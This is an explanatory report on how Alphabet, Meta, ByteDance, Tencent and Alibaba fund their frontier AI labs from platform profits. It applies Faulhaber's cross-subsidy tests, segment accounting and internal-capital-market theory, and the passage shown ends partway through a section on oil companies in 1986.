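# How consumer platforms pay for frontier AI labs, and what the funding does to risk, safety and accountability

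## The five companies, their labs and the meaning of cross-subsidy

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance of its time. Building such models and running them for the public costs billions of dollars a year. Google, Meta, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are platform companies, which make most of their money from mass-market online services such as search, social media, games and shopping, and often also have a cloud computing business. Each funds an in-house AI lab from its own budget. OpenAI and Anthropic began as separate companies and cover their losses by selling shares or borrowing.

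Economists call it a cross-subsidy when a company uses profits from one business to cover another's losses. Whoever pays for a lab may influence how quickly it releases models, how much it spends on safety and whom it answers to. Funding from a rich parent makes a lab less dependent on rushing out products to survive, but it may also reduce the pressure to stop a project that is going badly. Judging the overall effect requires knowing what the money buys and what counts as a subsidy.

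| Company | Lab and models | Business that earns the profit | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, the parent of Google | Google DeepMind; Gemini | Advertising on Search and YouTube, plus cloud computing | Listed in New York |
| Meta | Meta Superintelligence Labs; Muse | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram | Listed in New York |
| ByteDance | Seed; Doubao | Advertising and shopping on Douyin and TikTok | Not listed |
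| Tencent | Hunyuan, also called Hy | Games, advertising and payments, much of it through WeChat | Listed in Hong Kong |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Online shopping, plus cloud computing | Listed in New York and Hong Kong |

The profit column is a simplification, most of all for Alphabet, because Google's AI budget no longer comes from advertising alone. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Search and related services brought in $63.4 billion of the company's $127.6 billion revenue from July to September 2026, but Google Cloud earned $11.1 billion in operating income, equal to more than a quarter of the group's total.

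### What a frontier lab spends money on

The best-known expense is the training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to set the billions of numbers that make up a model. Researchers first test ideas on smaller models, which also takes chip time, and many of those experiments lead nowhere.

Once a model is out, every question a user types also uses computing time, which the industry calls inference. A training run costs the same however many people use the model, but inference costs rise with use, and a free chatbot's income doesn't rise to match unless it sells advertising or something else. Rao (饶, 2026) reported in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that Alibaba blamed a wider loss in its AI business from July to September 2026 on rising inference costs in its Qwen app and more spending on AI capabilities.

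Labs also pay researchers and engineers, partly in shares. Data centres add the cost of land, buildings, servers, network equipment and electricity. A company can use the same data centre to train a model, rank adverts and serve cloud customers, which makes the lab's share of the cost hard to determine.

### Profit, cash and segments

Spending on data centres and servers is capital expenditure, meaning spending on assets that last for years. The company pays for them more or less at once but deducts the cost from profit over several years, through depreciation. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*, a glossary for investors, gives servers a working life of generally six years, with an equal charge each year. A $60,000 server therefore uses $60,000 of cash but reduces the first full year's profit by only $10,000. Depreciation starts when the equipment is ready for use, so the company spends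 cash on a half-built data centre before recording any depreciation on it.

Free cash flow captures the difference. It is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, though companies define it slightly differently. From July to September 2026, Meta made a net profit of $9.9 billion but had a free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion, after capital expenditure of $34.9 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Alibaba's gap was wider relative to its profit. In the same quarter it made an operating profit of 29.1 billion yuan, but its operations brought in only 15.7 billion yuan in cash. It had capital expenditure of 50.5 billion yuan and a free cash flow of minus 34.5 billion yuan (Chen [陈], 2026, *阿里最新财报*).

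Operating profit is usually a better guide than net profit to what a platform can afford to give its lab. Operating profit, or operating income, is what the businesses themselves earn. Net profit, or net income, also counts interest, tax and investment gains and losses, which can outweigh the rest. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% while its net profit fell 24%, largely because it lost money on shares it holds in other companies.

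A segment is a part of a company whose revenue and profit the company reports separately. Companies can redraw segment boundaries, as Alibaba did in 2026. In its June-quarter results, *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026), Alibaba moved its model lab, the Qwen consumer business and the Qwen office product from a catch-all called "all others" into a new segment, AI Labs and Applications. Alibaba measures segment profit by adjusted EBITA, which is profit before interest, tax, amortisation (the gradual write-off of intangible assets such as patents) and certain other items, including share awards. The segment's loss therefore includes depreciation on servers but excludes the cost of shares awarded to researchers.

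### Faulhaber's two tests

The standard definition of a cross-subsidy comes from the regulation of public utilities. The economist Gerald Faulhaber proposed it in a 1975 article on pricing in public enterprises, and *Maximizing the U.S. Postal Service's Profits from Competitive Products* (Sidak, 2015) sets out the mathematics. The definition uses two kinds of cost. The incremental cost of a service is the amount that offering it adds to the company's total cost. The stand-alone cost is what an efficient company would pay to offer only that service, including a normal return on capital.

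Take a company with just a platform and a lab, and write TC for total cost, IC for incremental cost, SAC for stand-alone cost and R for revenue:

- IC(lab) = TC(platform and lab) − TC(platform only)
- SAC(platform) = TC(platform only)
- The lab receives a subsidy if R(lab) < IC(lab).
- The platform is a source of subsidy if R(platform) > SAC(platform).

Suppose, for example, that the platform would cost 60 a year by itself and the lab 50, but the two together cost 100 because sharing data centres and staff saves 10. The lab's incremental cost is 100 − 60 = 40. If the platform brings in 85 and the lab 15, the lab falls 25 short of its incremental cost, the platform earns 25 more than its stand-alone cost, and the company breaks even.

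The two 25s match because the company breaks even. Faulhaber proved the general version: in a company with no profit beyond the normal return on capital, the two tests always give the same answer. Platform companies are rarely in that position. For them the arithmetic needs one more term:

- platform's excess = lab's shortfall + company's profit beyond the normal return

If the platform's revenue rises to 120, its excess over stand-alone cost grows to 60, of which 25 goes to the lab and 35 is left for shareholders. A sufficiently profitable platform would earn more than its stand-alone cost even if it had no lab, so for companies like these the incremental test provides most of the information about cross-subsidy.

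If the platform's revenue falls to 60, the company loses 25. The lab's shortfall is unchanged, but the platform has no excess to cover it, so the money comes from reserves or from outside, as it does when investors fund a venture-backed lab. Sidak raises this problem for the US Postal Service, which lost money in most of the years he examined. He notes that in a loss-making company the incremental test can signal a cross-subsidy where none exists. The European Commission used a definition that avoids this problem in its 2001 decision on Deutsche Post, the German mail company. As Haller, Jaag and Trinkner (2019) recount in *Funding Universal Services*, the Commission looked for both a service that failed to cover its incremental cost and another service, or bundle of services, that earned more than its stand-alone cost.

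In *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services*, Faulhaber (2005) returned to the tests thirty years after his original article because people had so often misunderstood and misapplied them. They are also easy to misapply to AI labs. Suppose the lab and the cloud business share a cluster of chips that the advertising business doesn't need. The cluster's cost isn't part of either one's incremental cost, because the company would still need the chips if it dropped only one of them. Each can therefore pass the incremental-cost test alone while the two together fail it, so an analyst has to test groups of services as well as single ones.

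Faulhaber's method also treats the service being tested as the last one the company added, so the more existing infrastructure the service can reuse, the cheaper it looks. Sidak objects to the result at the Postal Service, which attributed very little cost to parcels and urgent mail because the letter network already existed. A lab likewise looks cheaper if it moves into data centres that were built for search. The objection weakens once a company builds data centres mainly for AI, because it would drop those costs from its plans if it closed the lab. The lab's incremental cost also includes money already spent on a training run, even though closing the lab wouldn't recover it.

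Revenue is harder still to attribute. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the company's AI investments were driving growth in search queries. If he is right, some of what Google books as search revenue is due to the lab. In the invented company, if 10 of the platform's 85 would be lost without the lab's models, the lab's true shortfall is 15 rather than 25. Outsiders cannot observe what Google would earn from search without Gemini, and perhaps nobody inside Google knows either.

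### Three things people call a subsidy

In discussions of AI companies, "subsidy" can mean quite different things. Often it means that profits from shopping or advertising cover a lab's loss for the year. Alibaba's AI Labs and Applications segment is an example. By Rao's figures, it lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion from July to September 2026.

Other people use the word for what is really investment, where a company spends retained profit on something it expects to pay back later. Nobody calls a factory subsidised because it has no sales while it is being built. Economists account for this by extending the with-and-without comparison over a longer period. *Cost Concepts for Utility Regulators* (Jamison, 2006) describes analysts who project a company's cash flows with and without the new output, then take the present value of the difference, which gives less weight to later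 cash flows. If a lab's extra revenue covers its extra cost by this measure, it needs no subsidy, however large its early losses. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has argued similarly that spending on AI computing should pay for itself within three years. But Alibaba can rent out computing capacity to customers, and a similar forecast for its Qwen lab would be much less certain.

In its most hostile sense, cross-subsidy means pricing below cost to weaken rivals. A cheap or free model can draw customers away from companies that depend on revenue from their own models. Berg and Weisman offer incremental cost as the benchmark here as well, and an example of Jamison's shows why. A dominant firm makes products A and B for $1 million and could make A alone for $750,000, so B's incremental cost is $250,000. If a regulator requires the firm to earn at least that much from B, a rival that can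 make B for $200,000 survives and one that needs $300,000 doesn't, which keeps the total cost of supplying both products as low as possible. Without that requirement, the dominant firm could use its profits from A to drive out the lower-cost rival too.

A company that gives away a chatbot might be doing any or all of these things, and its quarterly accounts would look the same. Calling the gap between revenue and incremental cost an investment requires a forecast that the money will come back, while calling it an attack on competitors requires evidence of the company's purpose or of the effect on those competitors.

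### What the accounts leave out

The existence of this kind of financing is public, though critics sometimes describe it as hidden. Alphabet states in its annual report for 2025 that it has centralised development of the frontier models that serve its businesses. But outsiders mostly can't find out the amount of the financing.

Alphabet reports the development costs of its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", which also includes philanthropy, shared finance and legal costs, some fines and settlements, severance pay and the results of currency hedging. According to Alphabet's glossary, consumer subscriptions to Google's AI plans count as revenue of the Google Services segment, while Gemini Enterprise belongs to Google Cloud. Nobody can carry out Faulhaber's incremental test on these accounts, because revenue from the same family of models is split between two segments and the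 development costs are reported outside both.

Meta and Tencent organise their segments around products and services, with no separate line for the lab. ByteDance, a private company, doesn't publish regular full accounts. Alibaba comes closest to showing the figure, although its segment mixes the lab with two products. The result also depends on internal prices, such as what the cloud business charges the lab for computing. These prices matter a good deal at Alibaba, which reported 18.3 billion yuan in sales between segments for the June quarter.

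Even a company that wanted to publish the cost of its lab would have to choose a rule for dividing the costs that the lab shares with the rest of the business. Jamison notes that analysts have wide discretion over such rules and that several acceptable methods can give widely different results. Any official figure for what Google spends on Gemini would depend partly on how much of its data centre costs Google assigned to Gemini.

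## How much platform profit goes to the labs

Only two of the five companies, Alibaba and Tencent, publish figures that approximate the share of platform profit going to their labs. From July to September 2026, Alibaba's AI segment lost the equivalent of about 24% of what the rest of the group earned. New AI products reduced Tencent's operating profit by about 18%. Outsiders can work out a rough upper limit on Alphabet's cost of developing its general models, a little under a fifth of the profit from its main businesses. Meta combines its lab's costs with those of Facebook and Instagram, and outsiders know ByteDance's profit only from press reports.

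| Company | Closest available measure | Amount | Share of profit made elsewhere in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Loss of the AI Labs and Applications segment | 10.5 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) | 24% |
| Tencent | Operating profit without new AI products, minus profit with them | 15.2 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion) | 18% |
| Alphabet | Net costs reported outside Google Services and Google Cloud | $9.7 billion | 19%, much of it unrelated to AI |
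| Meta | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| ByteDance | None | Unknown | Unknown |

The dollar amounts for the Chinese companies use the exchange rate in Alibaba's June-quarter results, about 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The three percentages are not directly comparable, because Alibaba and Tencent subtract what their AI products earn, whereas Alphabet's figure is almost all cost.

### Alibaba

The whole group made adjusted EBITA of 32.6 billion yuan in the quarter, according to Rao, and that is after the AI segment's loss. Adding the loss back gives the profit of everything else:

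- 32.636 + 10.503 = 43.139 billion yuan
- 10.503 ÷ 43.139 = 24%

E-commerce earned 38.9 billion yuan of this, and the cloud and chip business earned 8.8 billion. Alibaba's other businesses, central costs and accounting adjustments reduced the total by about 4.6 billion.

Earlier quarters show that the percentage can change a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. In the table below, the figures for July to September 2025 are approximate because they are worked back from the growth rates Rao gives.

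| Quarter | AI segment revenue (billion yuan) | AI segment loss (billion yuan) | Profit of the rest of the group (billion yuan) | Loss as a share of that profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 42.1 | 8% |
| July–September 2025 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 12.5 | 27% |
| April–June 2026 | 3.3 | 13.9 | 41.2 | 34% |
| July–September 2026 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 43.1 | 24% |

The segment's loss in the third quarter of 2025 was a third of its loss a year later, but it used up a larger share of the group's profit because e-commerce profit was only about 11 billion yuan. E-commerce profit has since risen by some 27 billion yuan, nearly four times the increase in the AI loss. Alibaba attributes the rise mainly to better results in Taobao's rapid-delivery business and greater efficiency elsewhere. Alibaba can afford a more expensive chatbot partly because it is losing less on rapid delivery, which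 is still unprofitable overall. The company hopes rapid delivery will make a profit in the 2029 financial year.

The segment's costs, calculated as revenue plus loss, were 14.9 billion yuan in the latest quarter and 17.2 billion in the one before. Revenue covered about 30% of costs, up from 19%. Two quarters are too few to show a trend, and a large, irregular expense such as a training run could easily lower that share again.

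Alibaba's AI segment combines the model lab with two Qwen products, but excludes much of what most people would call the company's AI business. The data centres and the chip designer T-Head belong to the cloud segment, which sold 17.9 billion yuan of AI-related products in the quarter, four times the AI segment's revenue. Alibaba says its cloud customers are adopting AI models. Unless the cloud business pays the lab for those models, some of the lab's earnings appear as cloud profit and the lab's loss looks larger than it is.

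Other omissions make the loss look too small. Alibaba describes the Qwen shopping assistant inside the Taobao app, and the AI tools it gives merchants, as part of e-commerce. If it also books their running costs there, e-commerce is paying for AI spending that the AI segment's loss leaves out. Adjusted EBITA also excludes share awards. These cost 3.0 billion yuan across the whole group in the June quarter, so the lab's part can't have been enormous, though AI researchers probably receive more than their share of the head count.

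The share also depends on how much Alibaba's cloud business charges the AI segment for computing. If it charged 2 billion yuan less, the AI loss would fall to 8.5 billion, cloud profit would fall by 2 billion, and the share would drop from 24% to 21%, with no change in Alibaba's total spending. If it charged 2 billion more, the share would rise to 28%. The 24% figure is good enough to show that the lab is a serious expense for Alibaba, but small changes in it mean little.

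### Tencent

Tencent has no AI segment. Instead it publishes its operating profit with and without a group of "new AI products". Its results announcement, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), names the main ones in a footnote: the Hy models, the chatbot Yuanbao, the coding tool CodeBuddy, the office agent WorkBuddy and Xiaowei, an assistant that Tencent is testing with WeChat's mini-programs and shops. The calculation is a subtraction:

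- 83.3 − 68.1 = 15.2 billion yuan
- 15.2 ÷ 83.3 = 18%

Both profit figures use Tencent's own measure, which leaves out share awards and some other items. Under standard accounting rules, its operating profit was 59.1 billion yuan.

Tencent also gives growth rates for operating profit without AI products, so it's possible to estimate how much these products reduced profit in earlier quarters. The reduction was about 4.6 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025 and about 10.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, give or take half a billion for rounding. The cost of AI products to Tencent's profit has roughly tripled in a year, including a rise of about half in the last three months. Operating profit fell 6% over the year, but would have grown 8% without these products.

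Most of the increase seems to have gone to research and development. Tencent's general and administrative expenses, which include research and development, rose by 9.8 billion yuan over the year, and research and development made up about 9.6 billion of that. Tencent attributes the rise to upgrading the Hy models, AI projects in WeChat and AI features in its other products. Some of this spending probably falls outside the list of new AI products, so it can't be matched exactly to the gap, but the two amounts are similar.

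Tencent's comparison is a weaker version of Faulhaber's with-and-without test. Tencent removes the AI products' recorded revenue and costs from its accounts and leaves everything else unchanged. If a Hy model helps WeChat sell more adverts, the 83.3 billion still includes the extra advertising profit but excludes the cost of the model. If Tencent had never built Hy, it might have earned less than 83.3 billion, in which case the true cost of the lab is below 15.2 billion.

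The advertising business has AI costs too. It kept 52% of its revenue as gross profit, down from 57% a year earlier, which Tencent attributes to AI running costs and the cost of content for its short-drama service. At the old margin, advertising would have made about 1.8 billion yuan more gross profit. An unknown part of this shortfall comes from AI, and the 15.2 billion may not include any of it.

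Tencent's gap is larger than Alibaba's in yuan, but that doesn't show Tencent is more generous, because its list covers more kinds of product than Alibaba's segment. Tencent also doesn't split the gap into revenue and cost, so readers can't calculate what share of its spending it earns back. For Alibaba's AI segment, that share is 30%.

### Alphabet

In *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026), Rijo gives the operating income of Google Services, the segment that includes Search and YouTube, as $39.2 billion for the quarter. Google Cloud earned $11.1 billion. Together they made more than the whole company did:

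- 39.157 + 11.12 − 40.576 = $9.7 billion

Part of the gap comes from losses at Other Bets, Alphabet's group of younger ventures, which includes the driverless-car company Waymo. The rest comes from Alphabet-level activities, a category that includes the development of Alphabet's general AI models and various corporate costs.

The gap grew from $4.3 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $5.9 billion a year later, based on the segment results in Alphabet's *Third Quarter 2025 Results* (2025). Other Bets accounted for $1.1 billion and $1.4 billion of those amounts, so Alphabet-level costs rose from $3.2 billion to about $4.5 billion. If Other Bets lost $1.4 billion again in 2026, Alphabet-level costs would have been around $8.3 billion, close to double the year before. A bigger loss at Waymo would lower that estimate.

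The $8.3 billion cannot all be treated as Gemini's budget, because Alphabet-level activities include some fines. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026), which goes through Alphabet's full quarterly filing, mentions a $1.0 billion charge for two fines under the European Union's Digital Markets Act. Currency hedging had the opposite effect. The revenue figures for Services, Cloud and Other Bets in 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) add up to $194 million less than the company's total revenue, and the difference is a hedging gain. A year earlier, hedging produced a loss of $207 million. Without the gain, the gap in 2026 would have been $9.9 billion, which is the most that general model development can have cost outside the two main segments.

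Even that limit covers only part of what Alphabet spends on AI. Google Services records the income from consumer AI subscriptions and presumably also the cost of answering subscribers' questions. Alibaba's segment loss includes the running costs of its chatbot, so a direct comparison would understate Alphabet's AI costs relative to Alibaba's.

Outsiders could once see more of this funding. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, has a British company that files its own accounts. For 2019, the company reported a loss of about £477 million on turnover of about £266 million. That year, another Alphabet company waived about £1.1 billion of loans and interest that DeepMind owed it. The waiver effectively turned the loans into a gift, and is one of the clearest examples of a platform company absorbing a lab's losses.

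In 2020, DeepMind reported a profit of about £44 million on turnover of about £826 million. Its turnover came from other Alphabet companies, which paid it for research, so its profit depended on how much the group decided to pay. The change from a loss in 2019 to a profit in 2020 is therefore very little evidence of whether DeepMind had begun to cover its costs. The same caution applies to the reported profits of any lab whose main customer is its parent company.

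### Meta

Meta's income is the simplest of the five. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion revenue, or 98%, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Meta has no large cloud business to help fund its lab. Asked in July about paying for data centres, its chief financial officer, Susan Li, described operating cash flow as "the primary pillar by which we are financing all of our ambitions" (Meta, *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call*, 2026). Almost all of that cash comes from adverts, so adverts pay for most of the lab.

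Meta has two segments: Family of Apps, which includes Facebook and Instagram, and Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality business. Yang (杨, 2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, reports that Family of Apps made an operating profit of $17.1 billion and Reality Labs lost $4.1 billion. The Reality Labs loss is almost certainly not the cost of Meta's AI models. In its results for the end of 2025, Meta forecast that spending on technical staff, particularly in AI, would be the second-largest cause of higher expenses in 2026. It also forecast that Family of Apps would account for the growth in expenses, while Reality Labs' losses would stay about the same. Both forecasts can be right only if Meta Superintelligence Labs is mostly or wholly part of Family of Apps.

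The lab's costs are therefore reported in the same segment, Family of Apps, as the advertising profit that covers them. The change in Meta's total costs over a year gives a rough idea of scale. In its third-quarter release, Meta (2026) reported costs of $51.6 billion, up from $30.7 billion a year earlier. A legal settlement with US states over teenagers' mental health accounts for $9.9 billion of the increase, which leaves $11.0 billion. Nearly all of that was in Family of Apps, because Reality Labs' loss shrank slightly from the $4.4 billion listed by the data site OpenCapital for the year before. The lab could account for most of the $11.0 billion or only a modest fraction, since the increase also includes spending on servers for ranking posts, cloud contracts and ordinary pay.

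Without the settlement, Family of Apps would have earned about $27.0 billion, 8% more than a year before, on revenue that grew about 26%. Higher costs took up much of Meta's growth, and AI is the most likely cause.

### ByteDance

The evidence for ByteDance is even thinner. The Information's *ByteDance's First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* cites three people with knowledge of the results. They said net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion in January to June 2026, while revenue rose around 30%.

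A fall in profit of 1% to 9% implies that ByteDance made between $20.2 billion and $22.0 billion in the first half of 2025. If profit had grown in line with revenue, it would have reached $26 billion to $29 billion in the same period of 2026, so the shortfall is about $6 billion to $9 billion. This is only an order-of-magnitude guess at the cost of AI, because it assumes that margins would otherwise have stayed the same and that nothing else reduced profit. It also doesn't separate spending on the Seed lab from spending on data centres for other uses.

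ByteDance is recovering some of its spending on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *ByteDance tops China's AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao*, cites a South China Morning Post report that the company's AI revenue is about $4 billion a year, before costs.

Reports of ByteDance's profit for a single year, including 2025, can differ widely and all be true, because "profit" can refer to several measures. Alibaba's net profit for ordinary shareholders in the latest quarter, for example, was 64.5 billion yuan under standard accounting rules but 19.9 billion by its own adjusted measure. The difference was mostly due to gains on investments. Changes in the value of an unlisted company's preferred shares can have a similar effect, and were the main reason Tencent's share of its associated companies' results was a 10.0 billion yuan loss in the June quarter. Listed companies publish a table that reconciles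 such figures, but a leak usually contains only one number.

### Do better adverts pay for the lab?

The companies have a good reply to all these calculations, which is that part of the advertising profit is really the lab's own earnings.

Meta has the strongest case. On the July call, Li said that large language models were helping Meta understand posts and videos in more depth, which improves its choice of what to show people. AI agents were doing some of the research on its recommendation systems, and advertisers had begun using the lab's image model, Muse Image, to make adverts. Yang reports that Meta showed 10% more adverts in the third quarter than a year earlier and that the average price of each rose 14%. Together, these increases (1.10 × 1.14 = 1.25) account for nearly all of the 26% growth in advertising revenue.

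Prices and volumes can't show what caused the growth, though. Meta had 3% more daily users, so each user saw about 7% more adverts. Better recommendations may have kept people on the apps for longer, or Meta may have fitted more adverts into the same amount of scrolling. Prices may rise because adverts work better or because there are fewer of them to buy. According to Rijo, Google showed 14% fewer adverts on its partner websites in the third quarter, and the price of each impression rose 14%. Income from those sites barely changed, so the price rise isn't proof of better AI.

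The timing also counts against the argument. Meta launched Muse Wonder, which Mark Zuckerberg called its first frontier model, during the third quarter. In the second quarter, before the launch, Meta's revenue grew 28%, slightly faster than in the third, with 14% more adverts and prices 12% higher. Google has had frontier models for much longer, but its search advertising is growing at less than half Meta's rate, with paid clicks up 8% and the price per click up 4%.

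The most likely explanation is that most of the AI behind Meta's advertising growth didn't come from its frontier lab. Meta has a separate organisation for recommendation systems, which were choosing its adverts long before the lab existed. VectorShift's summary of Meta's third-quarter 2025 earnings call describes work on merging three such systems, one each for Facebook, Instagram and adverts. The version built around a large language model was still in what Li called "early validation" in July 2026. Earlier and smaller models from the lab may well have helped, but a rise in advertising income in 2025 or early 2026 is weak evidence that a frontier model pays for itself.

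The possible benefit also differs a lot between companies. Meta's advertising revenue rose by $13.0 billion over the year, more than the $11.0 billion increase in its costs excluding the settlement, so AI could have paid for its own growth there. Alphabet's revenue from Search and related services rose by $6.8 billion, less than the $9.7 billion gap, though cloud customers also pay for the lab's work. Tencent credits AI with improving its adverts too, but its gross profit from advertising rose by only 2.0 billion yuan, against the 15.2 billion that AI products cost it. Alibaba's income from merchants' marketing and commissions fell 5%, or rose 1% after allowing for a change in how it treats payments to merchants, so there was hardly any growth to attribute to the lab.

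These comparisons are a little unfair to the labs, because growth is the wrong baseline. If people would otherwise have left Google Search for a rival's chatbot, a lab that kept them there earned its money even if it produced no growth. Pichai said that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, which is consistent with this explanation, but people could also have been searching more for other reasons.

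### Why dividing the bill differently doesn't help

It might seem that a fair accounting rule would settle the matter. Economists call an expense a joint cost when a company incurs it once for the benefit of several products, and a training run is about as pure an example as one could find. Take an invented company that spends 12 to train a model. The advertising business uses the model to earn an extra 9, and the chatbot uses it to earn 5, in both cases after paying their own running costs. Here are four defensible ways of dividing the 12:

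| Rule | Charge to adverts | Charge to chatbot | Adverts' result | Chatbot's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split it equally | 6.0 | 6.0 | +3.0 | −1.0 |
| By computing time used (25:75) | 3.0 | 9.0 | +6.0 | −4.0 |
| By total revenue of each business (97:3) | 11.6 | 0.4 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| By benefit received (9:5) | 7.7 | 4.3 | +1.3 | +0.7 |

The chatbot appears to need a subsidy under the first two rules. Under the third, the advertising business appears to need one instead. Under the fourth, both make money. Under all four, the company as a whole is 2 better off for having trained the model.

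Faulhaber's test doesn't require choosing a rule. As with a shared cluster of chips, each use of the model passes on its own, because dropping just one wouldn't save any of the 12. The two uses together bring in 14 against a cost of 12, so they also pass as a pair, and there is no subsidy.

Now suppose that the model adds only 5 to advertising income instead of 9. Each use still passes alone, but together they bring in 10 and cost 12, so the rest of the company has to cover the other 2. The accounting rule is the same, but the answer has changed because the advertising gain is smaller, and outsiders don't know that gain. A company also has to know it before it can apply the benefit-based rule, which looks like the fairest of the four.

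A platform could measure some of it by running its advertising system with the lab's models for some users and older models for others, then comparing the income. The experiment would miss the users who would have left altogether, and it would be hard to interpret if advertisers moved their budgets from one group to the other. Still, it would be far better evidence than average advert prices, and Meta and Google are well placed to run it.

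The price of computing also makes the lab's cost hard to measure. Li said on the same call that Meta was receiving offers for its computing capacity "at multiples of what we paid for it". An accountant would count depreciation on the lab's chips, but the economic cost is what Meta could have earned by renting them to someone else. By that measure, the lab could cost several times more than any accounts would show, and the advertising business that shares those chips would cost more too.

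## How headquarters decides what a lab receives

An independent AI company that wants to train a bigger model has to persuade outsiders to pay for it, and they set a price, in shares or in interest. A lab inside a platform company has to persuade only its own headquarters. Economists call the process by which a headquarters divides money among its own businesses an internal capital market. It works roughly like this:

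1. Each business passes its profits up to headquarters. The managers who earned the money have no right to spend it.
2. The businesses ask for money, staff and, increasingly, computing capacity.
3. The chief executive and a few colleagues compare the requests and set budgets.
4. They watch the results and can move money, people or chips elsewhere whenever they like.

Outside investors price the company as a whole rather than any single project, so someone who likes Google Search but thinks Gemini is a waste of money has to buy both or neither. Internal funding can work better or worse than outside finance, depending on how much the executives know and what they want.

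### When headquarters beats a bank, and when it doesn't

The best-known argument for letting headquarters allocate money comes from Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*. Headquarters can take money from one project and give it to a better one, which he calls winner-picking. This can create value even if the company can't raise more money than its businesses could separately.

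Suppose a company owns a shopping business and an AI lab. Lenders can't judge the lab's research, so they will lend each business at most 100 against its assets. If the research is going well, the first 100 invested in the lab returns 150 and the second returns 140, while 100 invested in shopping returns 105. If the two businesses were separate companies, each would borrow and invest 100, and together they would end up with 255. A headquarters that owns both can borrow 200 against the combined assets, give it all to the lab and end up with 290.

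Headquarters owns the shopping business, so it can forbid the business to borrow. If a bank refused to lend to the shopping company, the company would borrow from another bank.

Now suppose the research is going badly, so that the lab's first 100 returns 110 and its second only 70. If headquarters still gives the lab all the money, the company ends up worse off than two separate companies would be.

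| State of the lab's research | Each business borrows 100 | Headquarters gives the lab 200 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going well | 150 + 105 = 255 | 150 + 140 = 290 | +35 |
| Going badly | 110 + 105 = 215 | 110 + 70 = 180 | −35 |

Headquarters makes the same decision in both rows, so an outsider who sees only the lab's budget can't tell which row the company is in. If the two rows are equally likely, the lab's second 100 returns 105 on average, the same as shopping. Favouring the lab therefore gains nothing on average unless executives can tell good research from bad. If they can, they would favour it only when the research is going well and would earn 17.5 more on average, so the whole benefit of an internal capital market in this example comes from their knowledge.

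Stein's model implies that headquarters may do better when it oversees a small, focused set of projects. To divide a fixed budget, executives only need to rank projects against each other, which is easier when the projects are similar. An executive who has spent years on web search may be a decent judge of language models, but that experience helps less in judging virtual reality headsets.

### Spare cash and internal lobbying

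Executives may also fund the worse project even when they know which one is better. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers tend to invest too much when they have spare cash. On this view, a rich parent company is a danger because it has more money to waste.

But Jensen's argument is about how much a company invests in total. It doesn't explain why a company would put money in the wrong divisions, since even an executive who wants a big empire would presumably prefer a valuable one. Scharfstein and Stein, in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, offer an explanation based on what division managers do. In their model, a manager can spend time running the division or strengthening his bargaining position, for instance by raising his profile with other employers. The manager of a weak division gives up little by neglecting it, so he has more reason to work on his bargaining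 position.

When the division manager then threatens to leave, the chief executive can offer him more pay or a bigger budget for his division. Shareholders would usually prefer her to pay him in cash. She may prefer to give him the budget, because shareholders bear most of the cost of the bad investment, while cash pay uses up money she could spend on things she enjoys or reduces the profit she is about to report. Strong divisions then subsidise weak ones, which Scharfstein and Stein call "socialism".

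Their model also puts a limit on the damage. Write γ for the personal benefit that a manager gets from each dollar his division produces, and φ for the chief executive's benefit from each dollar the company produces. She stops favouring the weak division, at the latest, when

- return on the last dollar in the strong division ÷ return on the last dollar in the weak one = 1 + γ/φ

If both of them get 5 cents per dollar, the ratio is 2, so the strong division could be passing up investments twice as good as those the weak one is making. If she owned the whole company, φ would be 1 and the ratio would be only 1.05. In an earlier study, Scharfstein had found a similar pattern in conglomerates, whose investment followed each business's prospects more closely when top managers owned more of the shares.

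In the bad row of the table, shareholders would have been better off paying the head of the lab any bonus below 35 than giving the lab the extra 100. Leading AI researchers are well placed to make such threats, because rival labs offer some of them enormous pay. They ask for computing capacity as well as money. The model is hard to apply here because chips are a researcher's main tool, so a large allocation could be a costly way of keeping a star, a sensible investment, or a mix of the two.

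### What oil companies did in 1986

It's hard to show that one business's budget depends on another's profit, because the same conditions often help both. In *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997), the economist Owen Lamont avoided this problem by studying the 1986 fall in oil prices. Oil companies then owned many other kinds of business, such as Mobil's Montgomery Ward department stores. Cheaper oil gave the owner of a department store no obvious reason to invest less in it, and it should have helped chemical plants that used oil as a raw material.

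Lamont compared investment in 39 non-oil units of 26 oil companies with the median for each unit's industry. The companies cut investment in these units significantly, by an average of about 1.5 percentage points relative to sales, and mostly in units that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985.

Lamont's explanation was that the companies were short of cash and found outside money more expensive. An economist at the Federal Reserve Board went through the accounts of the same 26 companies and disagreed. As Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, points out, a company that runs into a cash limit should see its cash flow fall by more than its investment. Only 12 of the companies fitted that description:

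| Change from 1985 to 1986 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Cash flow rose, but investment fell | 6 |
| Cash flow fell, but investment rose | 1 |
| Investment fell by far more than cash flow | 7 |
| Investment fell by less than cash flow | 12 |

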